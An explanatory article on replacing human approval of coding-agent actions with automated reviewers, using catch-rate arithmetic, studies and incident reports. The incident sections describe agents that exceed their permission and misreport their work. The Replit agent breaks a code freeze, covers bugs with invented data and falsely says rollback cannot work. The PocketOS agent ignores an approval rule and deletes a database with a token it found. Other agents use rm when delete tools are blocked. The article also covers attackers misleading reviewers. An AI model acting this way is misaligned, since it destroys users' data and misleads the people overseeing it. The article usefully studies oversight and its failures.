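Suppose two teams use the same agent, and it proposes 100 harmful actions a year to each. The first team approves commands the way the testers did and lets 86 through, while the second lets five through. If both switch to a classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions, each can expect 17 a year. The first team's old record would therefore overstate the number of harmful actions to expect under the classifier, and the second team's would understate it.

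A clean record needs the same adjustment. For the careful team, the 0.03% limit from 10,000 supervised actions without harm becomes about 0.1% under the classifier, if the two catch rates are right. The 17% figure is uncertain, so the careful team's ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.

The formula also holds only if the classifier reviews everything the person reviewed. In auto mode, edits inside the working directory skip the classifier. Anthropic reasons that users can check these edits through version control, but they can't do that for a file outside it, such as the only copy of a local settings file. The 17% miss rate appears to be for commands. If a fifth of the agent's harmful proposals were unreviewed edits, the overall miss rate would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 34%, and harm for the careful team would rise by a factor of 6.7. Harm would rise much less for a user who was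 already letting edits through in `acceptEdits` mode.

The agent's proposals may change too. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so it may guess where it would previously have asked. Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck, so an early mistake has more time to spread before a person looks at the work. But the classifier's blocks come with a reason, unlike a user's bare "no", so the agent can recover at once.

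### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on cases designed to be difficult. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 infrastructure requests. Each made the user's aim clear but left open which resources the agent should touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation.

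Unreviewed edits contributed to this. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project that never reached the classifier, and agents often edited a file directly when the command they expected to use was unavailable. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

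This result doesn't contradict the 17% from March, since Ji and colleagues chose requests that invited misunderstanding, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since their April test. No person reviewed the same actions, so the result can't show how much better or worse the classifier is than a human approver either. A careful user would have one clear advantage, though, because they know what they meant by the request.

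A command's text can also be a poor guide to what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine request to delete old build files and compile again. The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines whether the command deletes only those files or the source code and its history.

One test of auto mode used 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also damages an unrelated file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmful tasks and 3.9% of the harmless twins. Damage occurred in 62.7% of the harmful tasks.

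Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's classifier with a reviewer that used the same model but had more evidence. Their system ran each command in a sandbox, reported the changes to the reviewer, and undid them if the reviewer objected. Damage fell to 6.9%. On a broader set of development tasks, where the dangers were less deliberately hidden, harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The test used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the percentages may not apply to Claude. But the comparison suggests that a reviewer's catch rate depends heavily on the information it has. A person who opens the Makefile before approving can catch what the classifier misses, but is no better placed than the classifier if they read only the prompt.

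### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in ordinary use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

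Of these comparisons, only this one uses real work and real damage, so it deserves some weight. But it is not an experiment, and the two groups of sessions may have differed in many ways besides the approver.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't report how many sessions there were or how often the pipeline flagged each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2.6% of auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions ran longer, serious harm would have appeared in about 0.06% of all sessions in both groups, and the gap would disappear. If it flagged manual sessions more often than auto-mode sessions, the true gap would be wider than the published one.

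Users had to choose auto mode at that time, so the two groups of users probably differed. Manual sessions also included users with broad allow rules, which auto mode suspends. Part of auto mode's advantage may therefore come from reviewing commands that nobody reviewed in manual sessions. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the classifier judges better than a person who reads the prompt.

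Which tasks users give to each mode could matter even more. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode for work on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which a mistake can destroy production data, and their record will look worse than auto mode's even if human approvers catch more mistakes. Session length probably biases the comparison in the other direction, because auto-mode sessions are longer and have more chances to go wrong. A comparison per action might therefore favour auto mode more strongly.

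Using a model as the grader could add another bias. A grader that shares the classifier's blind spots would miss some of the damage the classifier let through, making auto mode look safer than it is. The grader would miss the same kinds of damage in manual sessions, but they would be a smaller share of the total there, because people also approve many obviously dangerous actions.

At face value, auto mode had 38% as much serious harm as manual approval. Based on the testers' results, the figure would be about 13%. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions in these sessions, a ratio of 38% would mean that manual users caught about 55% of them, four times the testers' rate. The groups differed in too many ways for this to be an estimate of how careful real users are. Auto mode did better in both of Anthropic's comparisons, but the size of the benefit differed.

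### More work and the case for switching

Among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. More productive developers may have been quicker to adopt it, so the switch may not have caused the whole increase. If it did, and harm per pull request stays the same, total harm rises by 25%. Harm per pull request would have to fall by 20% to keep the total level. For the careful team in the earlier example, 25% more work would turn the 3.4-fold increase into about a 4.3-fold increase.

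Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that typical users approve nearly every prompt, write rules that remove most of the protection, or use bypass mode. For someone moving from bypass mode, a classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions blocks the other 83%. Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. In tests by outside firms, auto mode resisted most deliberate attacks, but those tests don't measure how well it catches an agent's ordinary mistakes.

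Anthropic gives three examples from its own use. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked all three, so they wouldn't appear in a count of damage either. At a catch rate of 83%, 10,000 classifier-reviewed actions have an effective exposure of 1,700.

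The examples also show that the agent was still proposing actions that could have severe consequences. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and warns in its documentation against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations. This fits the arithmetic, because switching to a classifier is most likely to increase harm where the person has been checking carefully, and careful checking is most worthwhile for production changes.

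A team can use ask rules to require a person's approval for deployment commands and leave the rest to the classifier. These rules match a command as written, so they could miss a deployment that the agent starts through a script. The classifier provides some protection in those cases because it blocks production deployments and database migrations by default, but a user's message that names the specific action can clear the block.

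### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent, rather than the user, answers requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and its limits stay the same. A team that turns it on can therefore apply the harm ratio more directly than a team leaving Claude Code's Manual mode, because leaving Manual mode also removes the prompts for edits.

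*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

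Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far by sending data where it shouldn't, weakening security or doing something irreversible. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones, but they may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. The 9.7% miss rate therefore isn't good evidence that Codex's reviewer is better than Claude Code's, which missed 17% of a different set.

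The two companies also give their reviewers different information. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and it can run read-only checks. It could open a Makefile before approving the command that uses it, although OpenAI notes that it rarely runs such checks. The extra context also gives misleading messages more chances to influence the decision. In OpenAI's tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system to offer firm guarantees.

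OpenAI published no catch rate for human approvers on the same cases. If a careful person caught 95% of harmful requests to leave the sandbox, replacing that person with a reviewer that misses 9.7% would nearly double the harm from those requests. Total harm would rise less if much of it happened inside the sandbox, where neither approver reviews actions. If half of all harmful proposals stayed inside the sandbox, total harm would rise by only about 4%, so the agent's overall record would hardly change even though nearly twice as many harmful actions were getting out.

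## Incidents in which approval was missing or failed

The catch rates so far apply to approvers who saw the harmful action. In several well-known accidents with coding agents, probably nobody did, although users usually believed some check protected their data. The table compares four accidents by how much the user had come to trust the agent, which check the user relied on, whether software enforced it, and whether an approval prompt would have revealed the danger.

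| Incident | Trust built up | Check relied on | Enforced by software? | Would a prompt have revealed the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A week of fast, enjoyable prototyping | A "code freeze" | No | Probably |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Unclear | A second person's approval | Apparently not, for the account involved | Unclear |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unclear | A rule against destructive commands without approval | Apparently not | In part |
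| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Ten tasks finished without trouble | An instruction to leave the originals alone | No | Probably not |

### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he tried Replit, a service whose agent writes and deploys software from plain-language requests. This practice is known as vibe coding. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts what happened, based on his public posts.

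On 12 July, Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. He liked that Replit did part of the testing itself and let him deploy the result to production in the same place. On 17 July, which he called day seven, he described Replit as the most addictive app he had ever used. Three and a half days into his latest project, he had been charged $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, but he wrote that he wasn't even annoyed.

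His mood changed the next day, when he found that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. Then it deleted his live production database. According to Fortune, the deletion erased records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, mistakenly believing that this instruction would be enforced. Neither Fortune nor The Register reports that he had switched off an approval setting. On 20 July he complained in a post that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

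An enforced prompt would probably have helped here, even if the command was hard to read. During a freeze, the right answer to any request to change production is no, so the user doesn't have to work out what the command does. If he was away, the agent would also have had to wait for his answer. He may have been away, since he wondered in one of his first posts about the loss whether the agent had deleted the database between sessions.

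The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore databases. On 19 July, day nine by his count, he reported that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

The agent's other statements may be unreliable too. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. Journalists quoted these messages widely, but a language model generates such explanations after the event, and they may not match what led it to run the commands. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin's posts suggest that the project was only days old.

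Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development and production databases and improved its rollback systems. It was also working on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking their live code.

None of these safeguards requires a person to judge individual commands. If an agent working in development can't reach the production database, it can't delete the data there, however often it tries. This protects the data better than a prompt does, but with either one, a year without deletions would be very weak evidence about whether the agent still attempts them.

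Lemkin's first week was also weak evidence about the risk he was taking. He had seen that the agent could build prototypes quickly, which has little to do with whether it would respect a freeze on a live database. The invented data and false reports he found shortly before the deletion were better evidence of that.

### Kiro and the missing second approval

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and reported that the change involved had not required the usual approval from a second person.

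Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the article. It denied that AI caused the interruption and attributed it to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that decides what an account may do). Amazon argued that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or with a change made by hand. It also disputed the scale of the event, saying that only one service, a tool that helps customers track their AWS spending, had gone down in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false.

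The report and Amazon's rebuttal are compatible on the question of approval. A role with too many permissions could explain why nobody else had to approve the change, and Amazon didn't deny in its rebuttal that an agent made it. Amazon afterwards added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This fits the report that a second person's approval had been missing, though Amazon might instead have tightened an existing rule.

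Both sides had a reason to prefer their explanation of the outage. An outage caused by a company's own AI attracts more attention than one caused by a permissions mistake, and Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service. Amazon didn't publish the agent's instructions or the action that caused the interruption, so outsiders can't judge whether a reviewer would have recognised the danger.

If AWS engineers had come to trust Kiro while colleagues approved its production changes, the misconfigured role removed that approval without anyone deciding to remove it. A developer who turns on bypass mode knows that the agent will stop asking for approval, but when a role is misconfigured, everyone may still believe that the approval step exists. They may then credit that step for a lack of accidents that has other causes.

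### PocketOS and the found token

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup, and its backups. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and used an access token it had found. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*.

Halder reports in *Claude-Based AI Tool Wipes Entire Company Data in 9 Seconds* that, by its own account, the agent disregarded a safeguard against running destructive or irreversible commands without the user's explicit approval. An agent would have to find a way around a gate that the harness enforces, so the safeguard was probably a written rule that the agent could ignore, like Lemkin's freeze.

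The token made matters worse because a service normally carries out any request that comes with a valid token, whoever sent it. An agent that can read files can also use any credentials in them, even though PocketOS may have thought about which credentials it gave the agent. Reading a file usually needs no approval, so in a case like this the approver's last chance to stop the damage is when the agent asks to send the request that uses the token.

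An approval prompt for that request might well have shown that the agent wanted to delete something. It is less likely to have shown that the backups would disappear too, because that depends on how the hosting service stores them, not on the text of the command. A user who thought a recent backup existed might have approved a deletion they would otherwise have refused.

Tom's Guide recommends manual confirmation before terminal commands or destructive changes, tokens limited to what the task needs, and backups the agent can't reach. Confirming every terminal command would bring back the long stream of prompts that people stop reading. Limited tokens and separate backups don't depend on anyone paying attention. PocketOS still had one full backup, which was three months old, so the deletion put at most about three months of data at risk.

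The line about guessing instead of verifying in the Tom's Guide headline also comes from the agent. It plausibly describes the mistake, but it is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. A log of the commands, the token's permissions and the harness settings would be much more useful for determining which check failed.

### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the story on 25 September. By then, the post was gone.

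The project analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had a list of 11 repair tasks and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten tasks went well, and the last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing the repairs.

Antipov (2026) explains the failure most fully in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. It logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

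The script also damaged the folder where Git, the version control program, stores a project's history. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

*AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (Antipov, InternetUA and SC Media UK) doesn't report whether a prompt appeared or which permission mode was on, so the case can't yet be classed as a failure of human approval or as a result of its absence. The developer may have approved the script, in which case the approval step was in place but failed. Alternatively, a saved rule or the classifier may have allowed the script, or the session may have been in bypass mode. We can't assume a prompt appeared, because Anthropic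 had made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans the month before.

An approval prompt probably wouldn't have helped much, because it would have shown a command to clear out the old mirror, which was a sensible step in the task. To see the danger, the developer would have had to open the script, notice that it didn't check for junctions, and remember that the mirror was full of them. The classifier would have had a similar problem, because it doesn't receive tool results and so couldn't have seen the junctions in a folder listing.

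A technical limit might have worked better, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, a Microsoft system for running Linux inside Windows. A sandbox would also have had to block the agent from writing to the live project. Removing the agent's write access to the originals would have enforced the developer's instruction.

The ten successful tasks were weak evidence of reliability. Even if they had been similar and independent, ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% per task, at 95% confidence. The eleventh task also involved deleting an entire folder tree, and a developer who had looked for earlier tasks of that kind might have found none.

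All of this rests on one person's account. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

### Blaming the agent or its configuration

Others besides Amazon have blamed the way people set up an agent. A bot that summarised the Reddit discussion of the 48,000 files reported that commenters had harshly criticised the developer for neglecting basic practices, above all for having no remote copy. In the Replit case, Masad instead treated the deletion as a fault in his company's product.

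Under the formula r = p(1 − c), both sides can be right about the same accident. At AWS, a correctly configured role might have blocked the action, and a different agent might not have attempted it. Backups change neither p nor c, but they affect how much damage an executed mistake does.

Amazon is right that any tool could have caused the same problem, but that doesn't show that other tools, or engineers working by hand, were equally likely to cause it. If an engineer with an overly broad role made such a harmful change once in 10,000 actions, and an agent with the same role made one once in 1,000, the agent would cause ten times as many accidents per action. Amazon published no such rates for its engineers or for Kiro.

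Whom a company blames for an accident also affects the agent's record. If it files the accident under user error and leaves it out of the agent's statistics, the harmful proposal isn't counted, just as refused proposals aren't. The next team to look at the record will see an agent that has never damaged production. If the company blames only the agent, it might replace the model but leave the role as it was, and the next model would work with the same missing check.

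When assessing an agent's record, technical access shouldn't count as authorisation. The token at PocketOS was valid, but nobody had told the agent to use it to delete the database. The Kiro case is harder to classify. If an engineer had asked for the specific change that caused the interruption, it was the engineer's mistake and not a harmful proposal by the agent. If the agent chose that change to accomplish a different task, it belongs in the agent's record even if the role permitted it.

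### The 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues' study of file misuse covers 290 reports, many more than these four cases. The reports end in March 2026, before the PocketOS incident and the one involving 48,000 files. The study covers only the misuse of files, while Replit and PocketOS lost databases. Users had filed 205 of the reports as issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

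Of the 290 reports, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrations of an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 |
| The model didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
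| The model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| The harness's protection failed | 147 |
| The harness's policy was too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The prompt didn't tell the user enough | 31 |

Many reports appear in several rows. Grouped by role, the model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. These total 491, or about 1.7 per report, which is another reason not to expect a single cause. The balance between the three depends partly on the categories, and Zhong and colleagues later built a filesystem to fix the problems they attribute to harnesses.

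The 56 reports of unfollowed instructions resemble the Replit case. In 38 of them, the model had the instruction and ignored it. In 28, including some of the same reports, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context, the text it works from, when the harness condensed a long session to save space. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one missing from its context. If a user declares a freeze early in a long session, the model may therefore lose that instruction later without any sign to the user.

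In one report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. This is closer to a developer no longer approving actions than any of the four incidents are. The protection might not have saved the files, though, because agents in other reports used the shell command `rm` when their built-in delete tool was blocked.

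The reports also describe dangers that were visible but easy to miss. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell interprets an unquoted tilde as that directory. An approver who knew about the file and saw the tilde in the approval prompt might have thought the command was correct.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded the type and severity of damage in the incidents and demonstrated attacks. Overwriting and other writes made up 44%, deletion 39%, and leaked secrets the rest. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Among cases where they could tell whether the damage could be undone, 40% were unrecoverable (23% a total loss and 17% a partial one), 31% were easy to repair, for example with Git, and 29% took substantial effort to repair.

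These shares cover only cases that became public. People are more likely to write about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the share of unrecoverable damage among all accidents is probably below 40%. Some losses that seemed permanent may also have been recoverable. In 11% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it made false statements about what had happened, including invented recovery steps. Lemkin did not learn that his data was recoverable until he tried the rollback.

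### Counting accidents without counting use

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because the number of sessions or actions they came from is unknown. The study contains 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but Claude Code would have the lower rate of reports if people used it ten times as much as Cursor over the period.

The share of accidents that become public is just as uncertain. The 158 confirmed incidents would imply a total of 1,580 if one in ten became public, or 158,000 if one in a thousand did. The share probably also differs between products, since a product with a busy public issue tracker will collect more reports than one that handles complaints privately.

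The same gap makes it impossible to read the danger of automatic approval from the 80 reports that involved it. They are 28% of the total, which sounds like a lot. But the comparison depends on how much of all agent use had automatic approval. If s is that share, and users report problems equally often in both settings, then

rate of reports with automatic approval / rate without it = (80 / s) / (210 / (1 − s))

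| Assumed share of use with automatic approval | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 |
| 25% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.4 |

The 80 reports could mean that problems were more than three times as common under automatic approval, or less than half as common, depending on what share of sessions used it. Anthropic's figure for Claude Code falls between these cases, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in bypass mode in June 2026, but it covers only one product and dates from after the study ended. The other 210 reports can't all be treated as cases of careful human approval, because some describe actions that the harness allowed by default and some may come from users who didn't mention their settings.

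People who report incidents publicly can also blame the wrong program, because the damage is easy to confirm but the agent's role in it may be only a guess. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News debated a report that Claude Code was repeatedly resetting a user's repository and destroying uncommitted work. The user later found that the cause was a tool of their own, which they had left running on the same machine. One commenter noted that turning Claude off for ten minutes would have tested the theory.

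After a well-publicised accident, people often cite similar ones. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* notes that PocketOS's founder, Crane, cited several in his account of the deletion, including a $57,000 loss from a deleted content management system and a user who lost a dissertation after asking an agent to find duplicate articles. Such lists are useful for learning how agents fail, but people add to them by looking for failures, and no one compiles a matching list of uneventful sessions.

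### Whether approval would have prevented the damage

Data on how much people used each mode would still not show how many accidents approval would have prevented. That depends on whether the person would have refused the action, which a report of an unreviewed action cannot show because the person was never asked.

Suppose each of the 80 reports with automatic approval had involved one harmful action, and a prompt had appeared for it. Approvers who caught 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would have stopped about 11. They would have stopped 48 at the 60% catch rate in Yan's experiment, and 76 at 95%. The true numbers would probably be lower, because some of the reports describe weaknesses that had not yet done any damage. People who turn on automatic approval were also often tired of prompts, so their catch rate might have been near the low end of this range.

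The 31 reports of uninformative prompts show that approval can fail, but they don't show how often it does. When a user recognises the danger in a prompt and refuses, there is usually nothing to report, so public reports miss these refusals, just as a supervised record does.

Individual cases can still support a judgement about approval if the incident report is detailed enough. In the case of the 48,000 files, the useful details would be the permission mode, the exact text of any prompt, who or what answered it, and whether the developer had opened the script. Readers could then tell whether the person had missed a visible danger, approved something no prompt could have explained, or never had the chance to decide.

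## Estimating the discount before approval is removed

Public incident reports can't show how often an agent proposes something harmful, so a team that wants to stop approving its agent's actions has to estimate that rate, p, from its own work. It can sort the refusals in its logs, test how often its approvers miss harmful actions, have two people check the same actions, and let the agent run alone where mistakes are easy to undo. Each method can go wrong differently, so a team shouldn't rely on only one.

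### Logging and sorting refusals

The log should contain every proposed action, who or what allowed or refused it, and the details a labeller needs to judge it later. The labeller can then sort the refusals into those that averted harm, those that reflected a preference (such as not wanting to wait for a slow test), and those that stopped an agent that had misunderstood the task.

The groups overlap, because an agent that misunderstands a task can also do damage. In one of the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Refusing that deletion would have both corrected a misunderstanding and prevented harm. The labeller should therefore first decide whether the action would have done unauthorised damage, and use the other two groups only if it wouldn't have.

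Suppose an approver answered 10,000 prompts and refused 300, and the labeller finds that 8 of those refusals averted harm. The approver will have missed some harmful proposals too. Dividing by the catch rate corrects for those:

p = harmful refusals / (c × n)

If c is 80%, the 8 refusals imply 10 harmful proposals, and p is 0.1%. Here n counts only the proposals that the approver saw. Actions that a saved rule allowed need a separate count, because nobody had a chance to refuse them.

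Eight is a small number, so p could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.2% even if the catch rate is exactly right. Labelling adds to the uncertainty. If the labeller can't decide about another four refusals, the estimate itself could be as high as 0.15%.

When refusals have been counted, the cautious assumption is a low catch rate, rather than the high one assumed for a clean record with no log, because a poor approver must have missed more harmful proposals for the same number of refusals. If this approver caught only 13.6% of harmful proposals, as Anthropic's testers did, the 8 refusals would imply 59 harmful proposals and a p of 0.6%. The other 51 would have run, and somebody would probably have noticed damage from a few of them. If users would notice any damage and saw none, the catch rate is at least 69% at 95% confidence. This check is much weaker for leaked secrets and silent corruption.

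### Planting requests that only look dangerous

A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many the approver refuses. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the planted text replaced a real prompt. In live work, replacing the prompt would let the real command run without review, so the harness should show the planted request as an extra prompt, discard the answer and then show the real command.

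Software testers have long used the same idea. *Software Quality* credits Harlan Mills of IBM with fault seeding, in which testers put known faults into a program and count how many they find. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testing has found 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, the program started with 219/0.73 = 300 real faults, and 81 remain. This is the same calculation as dividing harmful refusals by the catch rate.

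Suppose a team plants 50 requests and the approver refuses 40. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. Across that interval, the estimate of p varies only from 0.09% to 0.12%, so chance variation in the planted sample matters less than chance variation in the count of 8 refusals. Estimating separate catch rates for different types of action takes more planted requests. If the approver refuses 8 of 10 planted deletions, the 95% interval for deletions runs from 49% to 94%.

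The bigger problem is making the planted commands realistic. Andrews, a software-testing researcher, found that faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults made by small mechanical changes to the code resembled real ones. Planted commands could well be easier to catch than real mistakes if they don't fit the task, as Anthropic's may not have. That would make the catch rate look too high and p too low. A team could copy the mechanical method by taking real commands from its log and changing one detail, such as the directory a clean-up deletes or the server a migration runs on.

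Many airports use threat image projection during live screening, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the inserted threats on average. Screeners there also judged 34% of a sample of the images to have visible artefacts or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

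Screeners may catch far fewer real threats than planted ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 95% among baggage screeners. Eight refusals imply about 9 harmful proposals at a catch rate of 88%, but 160 at a catch rate of 5%, so the estimate could depend heavily on how realistic the test is. The two catch rates come from different settings, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much planted threats inflate the catch rate.

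Planting can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and plants make them more common. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that experimenters have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more just by making targets rarer, and that radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searching for a rare letter T among Ls found more of the real targets when the experimenters added trials with known targets. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the added trials.

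So planted deletions may make an approver better at catching deletions but do little to help them catch leaked passwords. The improvement is good for safety while the planting continues, but it means a catch rate measured this month doesn't apply to last year's log. The team should start planting when it starts the log and keep the plants rare. Fifty plants in 10,000 prompts is already five times the rate of real harmful proposals if p is 0.1%.

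### Two reviewers on the same sample

Airports and hospitals can also have a second person check the same images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection more than having two people screen each case. Having two reviewers also makes it possible to estimate how much both missed, without using test images.

The method comes from biology. To count the animals in a forest, researchers catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and see how many already have marks. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its use in software inspections to 1992. For coding agents, two people would judge the same sample of logged proposals separately, without seeing each other's verdicts or the original approver's answers. Then

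estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 harmful proposals, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, so B seems to find about half. If B's 10 are half of the total, there are 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different ones, so they missed 4. Small changes in the overlap change this estimate considerably. With 5 in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 7 missed, and with 7 in common, about 2.

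The calculation assumes that every harmful proposal is equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate of missed proposals is too low. Suppose the sample also contained 15 harmful scripts that neither reviewer could recognise from the command. The reviewers would still find 12 and 10 harmful proposals, with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 4 missed, but the true number would be 19.

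Anthropic's planted commands allow a rough check of the formula, because their true number is known. The testers stopped 143, the classifier stopped 937, and both stopped 137. From these counts, the formula estimates that there were 978 commands and that 35 got past both. There were actually 1,053, and 110 got past both, so the estimate left out about two-thirds of the commands that both missed.

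Software engineers have found the same bias. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that the method underestimates the remaining faults because its assumptions don't fully hold in software development. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method using data from real inspections of requirements documents. Most versions tended to underestimate, and estimates from fewer than four inspectors were rather inaccurate. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Most teams won't have four reviewers to spare, so they should treat a two-person estimate as a minimum.

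Harmful proposals are also hard to sample when they are rare. If p is 0.1%, a random sample needs about 20,000 proposals to contain 20 harmful ones. Sampling the riskiest types is more practical. If 2% of deletions are harmful, 1,000 deletions contain about 20 harmful ones. Each reviewer also has to record which proposals they marked, because the formula uses the overlap. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for data without that overlap, but it needs counts from several inspected items and should be less precise.

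### Running the agent where its changes are reversible

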